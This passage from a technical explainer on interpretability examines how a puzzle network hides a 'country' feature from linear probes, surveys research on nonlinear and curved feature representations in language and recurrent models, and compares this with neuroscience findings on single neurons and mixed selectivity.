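where A is a symmetric table of weights for the squares and products. The boundary between yes and no can then be an ellipse or another curved surface, but training is as simple as for an ordinary logistic regression. Applied to the first eight principal components, the probe has 44 inputs: eight values, eight squares and 28 products. It reached an AUC of 0.973.

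The advantage over a small neural network is that one can read the shape from the weights. Any symmetric A can be rewritten as a set of perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … with one number λᵢ (an eigenvalue) for each, so that

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

When λᵢ is negative, the country score falls as a sentence moves away from zero in either direction along axis i. The probe's eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58 and six others between −0.93 and 0.70. The first axis was the most important by far, with an AUC of 0.944 on its own. It was also close to the food direction learned by a linear probe, with a cosine of 0.87. The solver got an AUC of 0.976 for country using only the squared value along that food direction.

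This solver had first tried simpler rules, including one that assigned each sentence to the group with the nearer average. That rule was right 49.5% of the time. Its boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two averages, so it is linear and fails for the same reason as the linear probe. The solver concluded from the failure that country sentences have no common centre, but the result doesn't show that, and the two groups in fact share a centre.

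The length of the whole activation vector separated country sentences somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.79, because their vectors were shorter on average. But length measures distance from the origin, where every neuron is zero, and it also varies with the other labels.

The quadratic probe's AUC rose from 0.86 with two principal components to about 0.99 with 12, then levelled off. The levelling-off more likely reflects the silent neurons than a country code with few dimensions, which was the solver's interpretation. If only about 11 neurons vary, 12 principal components contain nearly everything in the layer, and adding more can't help much however the country is encoded.

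### A magnitude, an exclusive-or or a distance

The three analyses arrived at three descriptions of the code:

- Country is the magnitude of the value along the food axis. Values near zero mean that the text names a country, and large values of either sign mean that it doesn't.
- Country is hidden in an exclusive-or (XOR) with food. The XOR of two labels is true when exactly one of them is true.
- Country is the distance from the centre of a plane.

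A simplified version of the code shows how these fit together. Let t, the position along the food axis, take only the four values of the folded code described earlier.

| Sentence mentions | Position t | Distance from zero | t, with its sign reversed if there is no food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 3 | 3 |

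The sign of t depends on whether a sentence mentions food, and its magnitude depends on whether the sentence names a country. Naming a country lowers t by 2 in sentences that mention food and raises it by 2 in those that don't. The four kinds of sentence are about equally common, so the two shifts cancel and a linear probe finds no overall difference.

The solver who described an XOR found a direction that separates country among sentences with the same food label, then multiplied the value along it by the sign of the food label. A linear probe could read country from the result with 93% accuracy, up from 43%. The last column of the table shows this product. It is identical to the column before it because t is negative exactly when there is no food, so reversing the sign of t in those cases is the same as taking its absolute value. The magnitude and XOR descriptions therefore involve the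 same operation on this axis, except that the magnitude description gets the sign from t and the XOR description gets it from the food label.

The algebra makes the XOR visible. Write f = 1 for food and −1 for no food, and c = 1 for country and −1 for no country. Then

t = 2f − fc

The product fc is 1 when the labels agree and −1 when exactly one of them is true, so it is an XOR in another notation. But t also contains the term 2f, so its magnitude alone is enough to determine the country label. If t were just −fc, its magnitude would be 1 for either country label. The solver's phrase "pure XOR" is therefore too strong for the food axis, where the squared value alone has an AUC of 0.976.

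The plane describes the same structure more completely than a single direction does. The solver who used the bottleneck probe explained the good result for k = 1 by comparing it to viewing a target edge-on, which turns the bullseye into a segment in the middle of a line. Some sentences far from the centre lie mostly along the plane's second direction, so they appear central when only the first is measured. Adding the second dimension raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.3%, which removed about half of the errors.

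The quadratic probe's eigenvalues support the same conclusion, although its author called the geometry essentially one-dimensional. With only the first axis, the region classified as "country" would be a slab between two parallel boundaries. The second eigenvalue closes the slab into an ellipse. For eigenvalues of −8.47 and −2.58, the ellipse is √(8.47/2.58) ≈ 1.8 times as long as it is wide, if other terms are negligible.

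### Independent labels in a shared position

The XOR description seems to conflict with another result. The solver with the quadratic probe had checked whether country was a combination of two other labels, such as food XOR person, by testing XOR, AND and OR on each of the 21 pairs among the other seven labels. None of the 63 combinations matched country on more than 51.2% of the sentences, which is about chance. The four combinations of food and country occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times, so those two labels were also nearly independent.

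The conflict disappears if we distinguish the labels from the positions in the layer. The labels describe the texts, and knowing that a text mentions food doesn't help predict whether it names a country. The network computes the position t from the text, and t can depend on both labels at once. Whether the food and country labels agree is not one of the eight labels, so a search through combinations of labels could not have found it.

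As in the parity code, any two of f, c and fc are independent, but together they determine the third. If one can read f and fc linearly from a layer, that layer therefore contains all the information about country, even though no linear probe for country will succeed.

The 63 tests covered only pairs of labels, so they could not have detected a rule that needs three labels at once. The interventions described below make such a rule unlikely, because moving a sentence within the plane changed the country answer but barely changed the other answers.

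### What one active neuron would look like

None of the three analyses gives a score or a pair of histograms for each neuron, comparing country sentences with the others. The closest is a set of histograms in the XOR analysis, one for each label, in which the country sentences lie between the others along a single axis. Its author correctly inferred that no linear probe works because the two groups have the same average. But the histograms show a direction that someone had already found, and histograms for a single neuron would look messier.

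Suppose an active neuron has the value 5 + t + g, where t is the position and g is 2 if the text mentions a colour and −2 if it doesn't. Suppose too that colour is independent of the other labels.

| Group | Equally common values | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a country | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't name a country | 0, 4, 6, 10 | 5 | 13 |

The histogram for country sentences is narrower than the one for other sentences, and a rule that answers no at 0 and 10 and yes otherwise is right 75% of the time. But the AUC is exactly 0.5 for country and 0.875 for both food and colour. A researcher who ranked labels by AUC would call this a polysemantic neuron for food and colour and not mention country.

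A second neuron with the value 5 + t − g would look the same but respond to colour in the opposite direction. The average of the two is 5 + t, which doesn't depend on colour and gives country without error. The sparse probe probably needed seven neurons for a shape that fits in a plane because each neuron mixes the plane with other labels, and it takes several neurons to cancel those labels out.

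If the researcher suspects that food changes how the neuron responds to country sentences, comparing histograms within subgroups, as in the parity code, is quicker than training a nonlinear probe. Among texts that mention food and a colour, the example neuron's value is 8 for country sentences and 10 for the others. Among texts that mention a colour but no food, it is 6 for country sentences and 4 for the others. This method is feasible with eight labels, but in a language model the researcher would have to guess which of many thousands of concepts to split by.

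### Moving sentences within the plane

The evidence so far comes from probes, which could find a plane that the network ignores. To test whether the network uses this plane, the solver who found it edited the layer's activations and ran the rest of the original network. Each edit changed a sentence's position in the plane and kept the other 62 dimensions of its activation vector fixed.

The solver placed sentences at many positions to map where the network's answer to the country question is yes, and found an ellipse around the centre. The solver then moved each sentence towards or away from the centre without changing its angle. For sentences without a country, moving inwards changed the answer to yes in 82.1% of cases. For sentences with a country, moving outwards changed it to no in 99.2%. The answers to the other seven questions changed in only about 1% of cases, so distance from the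 centre controls the country answer and little else.

The gap between 82.1% and 99.2% may come from the shape of the boundary. Two points at the same distance from the centre of an ellipse can lie on opposite sides of its edge, so some sentences moved inwards may have stopped short of the boundary. A sentence moved far enough outwards crosses the boundary whatever its direction from the centre.

The solver also replaced every sentence's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, and no other label lost more than about two percentage points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane. That is likely, but the test could have missed a faint second copy. The average position is near the centre, where the network answers yes, so the edit probably pushed every sentence strongly towards yes, and a faint copy might not have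 overcome that. Training a nonlinear probe on the other 62 dimensions would be a better test.

One can read food and sentiment almost perfectly from the angle in the plane, yet fixing the position there hardly affected the network's answers about them. The network must therefore have other copies of both outside the plane. It doesn't depend on the plane for food, even though country and food overlap there.

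### Comparing the probe's plane with the network's

Training the bottleneck probe selected a plane where country was easy to read. To find out which directions the network responds to, the solver calculated the gradient of the country output for each sentence, which requires no labels or probe. The gradient is the direction in the 64-dimensional space along which the output changes fastest.

The gradients can also help decide between the descriptions. If the network read country from one direction with a threshold, all gradients would lie along that direction. If it used only the magnitude along the food axis, they would lie along that axis but point both ways. If it measured distance in a plane, they would point towards the centre from all sides and fill two dimensions. The solver found that two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in the gradients. This supports the plane description,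 but not decisively, because the solver didn't report how much of the 97.3% came from the first dimension alone.

The overlap between the gradient plane and the probe's plane was 0.757. Identical planes score 1, and random planes in 64 dimensions score about 0.18. The best probes from different training runs scored between 0.68 and 0.76, and the weaker ones about 0.33. The solver interpreted this as strong agreement.

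The overlap of 0.757 is weaker evidence than it looks. The value for random planes matches a standard measure, the root-mean-square cosine of the angles between two planes, which gives √(2/64) ≈ 0.18. If that is the measure, two planes that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other already score √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, so 0.757 could mean one shared axis and a second pair of axes almost 70 degrees apart. The baseline of 0.18 is also generous to the result, because random planes confined to the 11 active neurons would score √(2/11) ≈ 0.43.

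The error could also go in the opposite direction. A probe's weights on silent neurons don't affect its predictions, so training doesn't correct them, and they can tilt the probe's plane away from the network's without making the probe less accurate. Recomputing the overlap on only the active neurons would remove both errors.

Silent neurons also complicate the interventions, because a patch along a direction can act through a dormant neuron, as described earlier, and this layer has 53 candidates. The risk applies to the edits within the plane and to a patch in the XOR analysis. That analysis used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the value along it between two inputs changes the output in the desired way. Patching a single coordinate reportedly flipped the network's answers, but a search that optimises for changes in the output may well find a dormant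 pathway if there is one. Repeating the edits with all silent neurons held at zero would show whether the effects depend on those neurons.

Dormant neurons probably don't explain the main result, though. The edits within the plane changed the country answer in the direction expected from the positions of real sentences, and they barely changed the other seven answers.

### From distance back to a direction

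One layer later, a linear probe can again read country with 96% accuracy. The solver who found the plane examined the 16 units in that layer that matter most for country, and they all work in roughly the same way. Each unit's response is divided by a line across the plane. Its output is zero for sentences on one side and rises steadily with distance from the line on the other. The active sides face outwards in different directions around the centre.

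On a single axis, two opposed units would be enough, like h₊ and h₋ in the folded code. In a plane, the network needs units that face in more directions. Suppose 16 units were evenly spaced around the centre and their lines all passed through it. For a sentence at distance r, their outputs would add up to between 5.03r and 5.13r at any angle. A weighted sum of ReLU outputs can therefore approximate a distance to within about 1%. The solver attributes the network's elliptical, rather than circular, boundary to the uneven spacing of the real units.

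A search through single neurons would turn out quite differently in this layer. Some of these units could be mistaken for the "no country" neuron in the folded code, but each responds only on its own side of the centre and works only together with the others. The network has the same information about country in both layers, but only the later layer has neurons whose averages differ.

### Why the network has such a code

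The layer before the puzzle's layer also contains the distance code. The values just before the ReLU are weighted sums of that earlier layer's outputs, and weighted sums can rotate or stretch a shape but cannot fold it. When the solver classified sentences by their distance from the centre, accuracy was 93.1% using the values before the ReLU and 94.8% using the values after it. The earlier layer therefore represents country both along a direction and as a distance, and the weights send the linear copy almost entirely to neurons that the ReLU sets to zero.

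Ordinary training seems unlikely to do this, because the later layers could have used the linear copy directly. The solver suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe, penalizing it whenever the probe could read country at this layer. Pushing the linear copy below zero would be a simple way to avoid that penalty. This is a good guess, but BlueDot says only that it trained the model.

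The solver who used the quadratic probe suggested instead that the network had run short of directions and put two features on one axis to save space. The silent neurons are strong evidence against this, because with 53 of the layer's 64 neurons unused, the network had plenty of room for a separate country direction.

A network built for a puzzle can't show how common such codes are in networks trained for other purposes. When BlueDot introduced the puzzle, it wrote that "Most neural networks represent features linearly in their activations". *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a …* provides the closest thing to a control, a new five-layer network trained on the eight labels with no penalty for linear readability. Three of the 64 components at the corresponding layer had to stay within a sphere, but the other 61 were unrestricted. A linear probe on that layer read country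 with an AUC of 0.9996.

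## Other nonlinear encodings, learned and designed

The puzzle network probably had a nonlinear code because someone trained it to have one. Researchers have also found unusual codes in networks that nobody trained to have them. Some of these codes are much further from linear than others, and the best-known example is almost linear.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They expected a sparse autoencoder to describe such a feature with several similar directions, so they grouped the autoencoder's directions that pointed roughly the same way and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early language model, one group placed the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups placed months and years of the 20th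 century in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

Suppose two components hold the circle exactly, with Monday on the first axis.

| Day | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
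| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If the concept is Monday, a threshold of 0.8 on the first component separates it perfectly from the other days. On the second component, Monday lies in the middle, with three days on each side. If all days are equally common, this component averages 0 both on Monday and on the other days, and the AUC is 0.5, as for the neuron 5 + t in the folded code. The same feature can therefore look like a linear code for Monday in one histogram and a nonlinear code in another.

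The code for Monday is linear, as is the code for every other day, because a direction pointing at any day on the circle gives that day the highest value. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) also notes that the days of the week may form a curve although each day is linearly separable. In this plane, only a class whose days are not neighbours is nonlinear. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their circles lie in an ordinary linear subspace, and by "non-linear" they mean that this subspace has more than one dimension.

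In the real models, position along another direction reflects how strongly the feature is present, and the circle's radius changes with it, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle determined which starting day the model used, whereas in the puzzle network the distance from the centre determined the country answer.

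GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions. So a regular shape in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that the model can compute with it.

It's also debatable whether the circle is the basic unit. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that one should be able to rebuild such shapes from one-dimensional features. It recovers geometric structure from how strongly the features in a set are active, without using their directions. One of its sets contains twelve month-related features. If the feature for March also responds a little to February and April, and the features for other months behave similarly, the twelve activation strengths themselves form a ring. A circle and a family of overlapping features can therefore be two descriptions of the same activations.

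### A character count on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens with no visible length.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear regression on the activations still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which by itself would suggest that the count lies along one direction. Ten features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder cover the curve. Each feature's activation rises and then falls over one range of counts, and usually two features are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count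 grows.

How well a single direction separates lines by length depends on the direction. The regression finds one along which the value rises with the character count, so a class such as "more than 75 characters" separates well. Along other directions, the value rises and falls repeatedly as the count increases, so lines of quite different lengths share a value.

The bends make some classes easier to read linearly. If a layer stored only the count n, no single threshold could separate the class "between 40 and 60 characters", because it lies in the middle of the scale. If the layer also stores n², the points lie on a parabola, and the weighted sum 100n − n² is at least 2,400 for exactly the counts from 40 to 60. In the puzzle network, by contrast, the shape prevents linear probes from separating a class.

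Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, 150 distinguishable positions along a straight line would need some very large activations. Second, the model can rotate a curve. To detect the end of a line of text, certain attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A close match then signals that the line is nearly full. With one dimension, the head could only multiply the count by the line width, and the product would grow steadily without marking any particular point.

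Each of these heads has an almost one-dimensional output, and one of them gives similar values for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The outputs of several heads sum to a two-dimensional curve on which the two cases are far apart. A single head is folded, like the neuron 5 + t, but here other heads resolve the ambiguity.

Removing the subspace that holds the count hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than otherwise. Replacing the activity in a six-dimensional subspace with its average for another count also changed whether the model broke the line. At the end of the computation, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

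### Onion codes

The clearest departure from linear encoding in a network trained only on its task comes from recurrent networks, an older type of network that updates one activation vector as it reads. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. By the end of reading, the vector must hold the whole sequence.

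In the smallest networks, each symbol has the same direction at every position, and its position determines its magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to remove the outermost layer before it can read the next one. It outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, receives that symbol back as input, subtracts it, and repeats the process with the symbol that is now largest.

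Decimal digits work in a similar way. Suppose one component stores three digits as a single number, so that 4, 7, 2 becomes 4.72, and all digits are equally common. Sequences whose first digit is 7 have values in a narrow band from 7.00 to 7.99. Sequences whose third digit is 7 have values spread over almost the whole range, as do sequences with any other third digit. The AUC for separating a third digit of 7 from the rest is therefore only 0.503, and the averages differ by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The component still determines the third digit exactly, but reading it requires subtracting the contribution of the first two.

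The researchers tested three hypotheses by editing the final vector to replace symbols and checking whether the network then output the edited sequence. The first assumed that each symbol had its own linear subspace, and the second assumed the same for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed that the network scaled a symbol's direction according to its position. The table shows the share of edits that worked.

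| Components in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear edits fail in the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly and so must have stored them. This failure is the evidence for a purely nonlinear code. Successful onion edits alone do not show that a network lacks a linear code, because onion edits also work in the large networks.

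Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear probe could read the sequence from the 64-component network in one step, but a probe designed to remove one layer at a time read it almost perfectly. Even a nonlinear probe can therefore miss a code if it doesn't suit the way the network stores the information.

Lack of space may explain why the smaller networks learned onion codes. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. The larger networks had more room and learned linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may also be short of space because they have far more features than components, but did not test this. Onion codes suit only tasks that read items back in a fixed order, so they're unlikely to be a general way of storing concepts.

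### How common nonlinear codes are

No one has a reliable count of nonlinear encodings, partly because every survey depends on the chosen concepts and tools. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 by how irreducible they looked, and the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, in some order. They could interpret few other groups, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

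Surveys that start from labelled concepts mostly find that linear probes do well. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested linear probes on arithmetic concepts, such as the units digit of an answer, in three language models, and the probes decoded 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%). But they typically used nine dimensions per concept, and the subspaces of most pairs of concepts overlapped more than chance would predict. High accuracy was therefore poor evidence that a concept had a structure of its own. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes were also accurate for ordered quantities in three models. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component held more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers. For the size of numbers, the first component held only 40% to 62%, and describing the shape took four or five. A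 linear probe can therefore be accurate even when the representation is curved, as with the character count.

A more direct test is to compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) did this for 17 concepts in passages of text, such as toxicity and hedging, and flagged a concept as nonlinear if the nonlinear probe's AUC was at least 0.03 higher. It flagged six concepts in two of the models and five in the third. The results are hard to interpret because two of the six, legal formality and negation, are also listed among the concepts for which the nonlinear probe did worse, which leaves at most four clear cases. A gap of 0.03 is also much smaller than the gap in the puzzle network, where the linear probe failed completely.

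*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations. In 61, the model's own output weights were enough to decode an intermediate layer. One more required a simple rescaling, five required a nonlinear probe, and no decoder worked on the other five. Neither of the first two methods is a linear probe trained for the task, so such a probe might still work on some of the five nonlinear cases. For the colour of an object, the nonlinear probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but it did at least as well on meaningless control labels, so this accuracy doesn't show that the layer encodes colour.

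Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, searched for nonlinear structure without labels. Their autoencoder replaces each weighted sum with a quadratic score, like that of the quadratic probe used on the puzzle network. In a small version of the language model Qwen 3.5, five dimensions described most scores well, though a long tail needed more. Without a constraint that favoured simple scores, most scores used many dimensions. The researchers conclude that dominant concepts are often roughly linear but have more complicated geometry around them. However, every score in this autoencoder is quadratic by design, so the results don't show what share of concepts a linear probe would miss. The study also didn't test whether the model uses the structure the autoencoder found.

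These results agree with the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. They also suggest that a complete failure of linear probes, as in the puzzle network, is unusual for concepts that people think to label.

### Simple features take up more of the activations

Concepts that are easy to compute may be easier to find than equally important concepts that are harder to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute both a simple linear feature and a more complex one, and the simple feature accounted for more of the variance in the activations.

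One explanation is that networks usually learn simple features first. To test this, the researchers trained the network on the complex feature and added the simple one only after the network had learned the complex one. The gap narrowed, but the simple feature still dominated. The simple feature could also be read with at least 98% accuracy from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network, so some of its advantage predated training. A later paper from the group, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that a nonlinear feature can have several non-equivalent representations.

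This is a problem for any search that starts with the largest differences in activations. Principal component analysis and rankings by the raw difference in averages tend to find simple features first, even if the network depends just as much on complex ones. The surveys above may therefore overstate how much of a network's computation uses linear features.

### The locker code

Designed networks can show how hard a code can be to find by searching single neurons. For the last part of the BlueDot puzzle, the solver who had found the plane trained a new network with the same eight labels and a 64-component layer. Three yes-or-no answers (whether the text is a question, whether it mentions a number and whether it mentions a colour) together select which of eight neurons holds the country bit. A neuron paired with the selected one holds the opposite value, and the other six stay neutral.

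Suppose a locker's value is 2 for yes, 0 for no and 1 for neutral. The table shows one locker's value for its own address, its partner's address and the other six addresses.

| Group | Own address (1/8) | Partner's address (1/8) | Other addresses (6/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a country | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't name a country | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the addresses are equally common and independent of the country label, the locker's value is 2 for an eighth of each group, 0 for another eighth and 1 for the rest. Its histograms for the two groups are therefore identical, so no score computed on single components can detect the code.

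A country sentence with one address leaves exactly the same values in the lockers as a non-country sentence with the partner address. The joint distribution of locker values is therefore the same for both groups, and even a perfect nonlinear probe on all eight lockers would be at chance. The address alone is also uninformative, so the concept exists only in the relation between the lockers and the address, as in the parity code.

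A probe can identify country sentences using only products of two components. For each pair of lockers, it subtracts the second value from the first, which gives 0 if the pair is neutral. It then multiplies the difference by +1 if the address is the first locker's and by −1 if it is the second's. The two addresses in a pair differ in at least one of the three answers, and any answer that differs gives the sign. The four products sum to 2 for every country sentence and −2 for every other sentence.

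The trained network comes close to this ideal. It answers the country question correctly 98.9% of the time, and the selected locker holds the right bit for 99.0% of test sentences. A linear probe on all 64 neurons has an accuracy of 0.636, while a quadratic probe reaches about 0.99. The linear probe probably scores above 0.5 because the other neurons carry some information about the label. A nonlinear probe on the 56 neurons that aren't lockers reaches 0.666.

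Rewriting the selected pair of lockers flipped the network's country answer in 94.5% of cases, and setting all lockers to neutral reduced accuracy to 50.3%. The network therefore uses the lockers, even though none of the eight would separate the groups in the ideal code. Ablating a single locker could easily fail to reveal this, because it would affect only the quarter of sentences whose address selects its pair, and the other locker in the pair would still hold the answer for those.

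Rewriting a pair that the address had not selected flipped 28.7% of answers. It should have changed nothing, so the network's selection is imperfect. Part of the effect may also come from the edit itself, because it makes two pairs active at once, which would never happen in the ideal code.

### A perfect code that the network ignores

In another contestant's network, three of the 64 components separate the country sentences from the others almost perfectly, but the network hardly uses them. In the space of these three components, country sentences lie near a sphere, and the others lie near a larger sphere with the same centre.

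If points are spread evenly over a sphere, each coordinate is spread evenly between minus and plus the radius. With radii of 1 and 2, each component would range from −1 to 1 for country sentences and from −2 to 2 for the others, before a constant is added to keep it positive after the ReLU. Both groups have the same average and the AUC is 0.5, but a rule that answers yes only in the inner range is right 75% of the time. All three components would therefore pass a test for differences in spread.

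In the trained network, distance from the centre separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9998. The contestant then replaced the three values with points from the inner or outer sphere and kept the other 61 components fixed. The country logit, the score that the network converts into a probability, differed between the two replacements by an average of 0.0188. A difference of that size changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

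This is because the other 61 components alone identified country with an AUC of 0.9998, so the later layers could read the label from them without the spheres. The contestant also trained a version in which the other components revealed little about the label. Both versions were then rebuilt with a helix, where country sentences lie closer to the helix's central curve.

| Network | AUC of the three components' shape | Change in country logit | AUC of the other 61 components |
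|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, with another copy | 0.9998 | 0.0188 | 0.9998 |
| Spheres, with little other information | 0.9997 | 3.5004 | 0.5728 |
| Helix, with another copy | 0.9996 | 0.0389 | 0.9996 |
| Helix, with little other information | 0.9927 | 2.6884 | 0.5681 |

The two sphere networks have practically the same AUC, but the edit's effect is about 186 times as large in the second. No histogram or probe on the three components would reveal this difference. In the second network, setting the three components to zero reduced the AUC of the country output to 0.53, and exchanging their values between sentences moved the country logit about 92 times as much as exchanging the values of the other seven.

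The contestant had trained the first network to put the label on the spheres, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces an unused copy this good. But it does show that a network may not use a shape that separates the label, even when the separation is nearly perfect and someone deliberately put the shape there.

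## Recordings from brains

Neuroscientists were arguing about single cells and populations long before anyone could read out every component of a network. They measure a neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, and compare it between groups of stimuli. The firing rate corresponds to a component's value in a network.

### One cell, one person

*Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) set out the single-neuron view as five "dogmas". One holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Another holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. On this view, several neurons together would represent a grandmother, rather than a single "grandmother cell", but an experimenter could still hope to find out what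 each neuron stands for.

The most famous evidence for this view comes from people with electrodes implanted in their brains. Earlier recordings in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, had found cells that fired for whole categories, such as faces or animals. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported cells there that fired selectively for very different pictures of the same thing. The best known responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The pictures looked so different that a shared colour or outline is unlikely to explain the responses.

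But researchers can only find out whether a cell responds to the things they show. Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responds to a random 20 of them. If researchers show pictures of 100, the chance that the cell responds to exactly one is about 9%, and the chance that it responds to more than one is below 0.5%. Among 1,000 such cells, about 95 would respond to at least one picture. About 91 of those would appear to respond to only one person, place or object, but each would also respond to 19 others that the researchers didn't show. Knauer and Rodner's selectivity score for neurons in TabPFN had the same weakness.

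The discovery of an Aniston cell is also evidence against a strict grandmother-cell code. If only one neuron among millions responded to her, electrodes that sample a few hundred neurons would almost never record from it. More likely, many cells respond to her, and each responds to other things too.

The experimental procedure may also matter. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues note in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* that the one-object cells came from experiments in which people told objects apart over multiple presentations. Other recordings, from humans and other primates, had shown many neurons that each encoded several objects. This is the population view, in which the pattern across many cells identifies an object and a single cell's response is usually not enough to identify it.

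### Nonlinear mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing rate depends on more than one variable. The mixing is linear if the rate is a sum of separate contributions, r(a, b) = r₀ + f(a) + g(b), and nonlinear if no such sum fits. For two values of each variable, the test is whether

r(a, b) − r(a, b′) − r(a′, b) + r(a′, b′)

equals zero. This quantity is called the interaction. The table gives invented firing rates for four neurons while an animal remembers object C or D in one of two tasks.

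| Neuron | C, task 1 | C, task 2 | D, task 1 | D, task 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the object only | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Linear mixing | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixing | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nonlinear, no average preference | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The last neuron averages 10 spikes per second in each task and for each object, so a researcher who compared averages would conclude that it encodes neither. But together with the first neuron, it determines the task, much as the two components of the parity code determine the country label.

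### Decoding a variable that no cell prefers

*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) traces the term "mixed selectivity" to work by Rigotti and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition task, it then saw a second sequence and released a bar if this matched the first. In the recall task, it then saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

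Most neurons were selective for at least one of the three variables (first object, second object and task), and many mixed them nonlinearly. One cell responded when object C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to A or D as the second object, but only in the recall task and only after C.

The researchers first trained a decoder to read each variable from all 237 neurons, and its accuracy peaked near 100% for all three. They then removed selectivity for the task by adding noise to each neuron's responses so that its average rate became the same in both tasks, while the differences between individual conditions remained. They removed selectivity for each object in the same way. No neuron then had an average preference for the targeted variable, but the decoder could still read all three variables from the population. Its accuracy rose with the number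 of neurons. Subtracting the linear part of each neuron's response instead of adding noise gave similar results.

Accuracy in decoding the task was at chance at the beginning of the trial and rose towards its original level as the monkey saw more objects. This makes sense because there are only two conditions before any object appears, and giving them the same average leaves nothing to tell them apart. Once there are 12 pairs of objects per task, a neuron can favour recognition for some pairs and recall for others.

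The edit resembles the one that *LEACE* makes to a model's activations, so by the theorem on equal averages a logistic probe for the task would learn nothing from the edited population. A decoder can still recover the task by first identifying the condition and then looking up its task. In the parity code, for instance, a straight line can separate any one corner of the square from the other three, even though no line separates the two groups.

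Someone searching the edited data for task neurons would have found none and could have wrongly concluded that these cells do not store the task. In the real population, however, single neurons did have preferences, and the experiment cannot show whether the monkey's brain relied on them, on the interactions, or on both.

Researchers disagree on how common nonlinear mixing is. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity*, researchers have found little purely linear mixing. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compares, though more in the prefrontal one.

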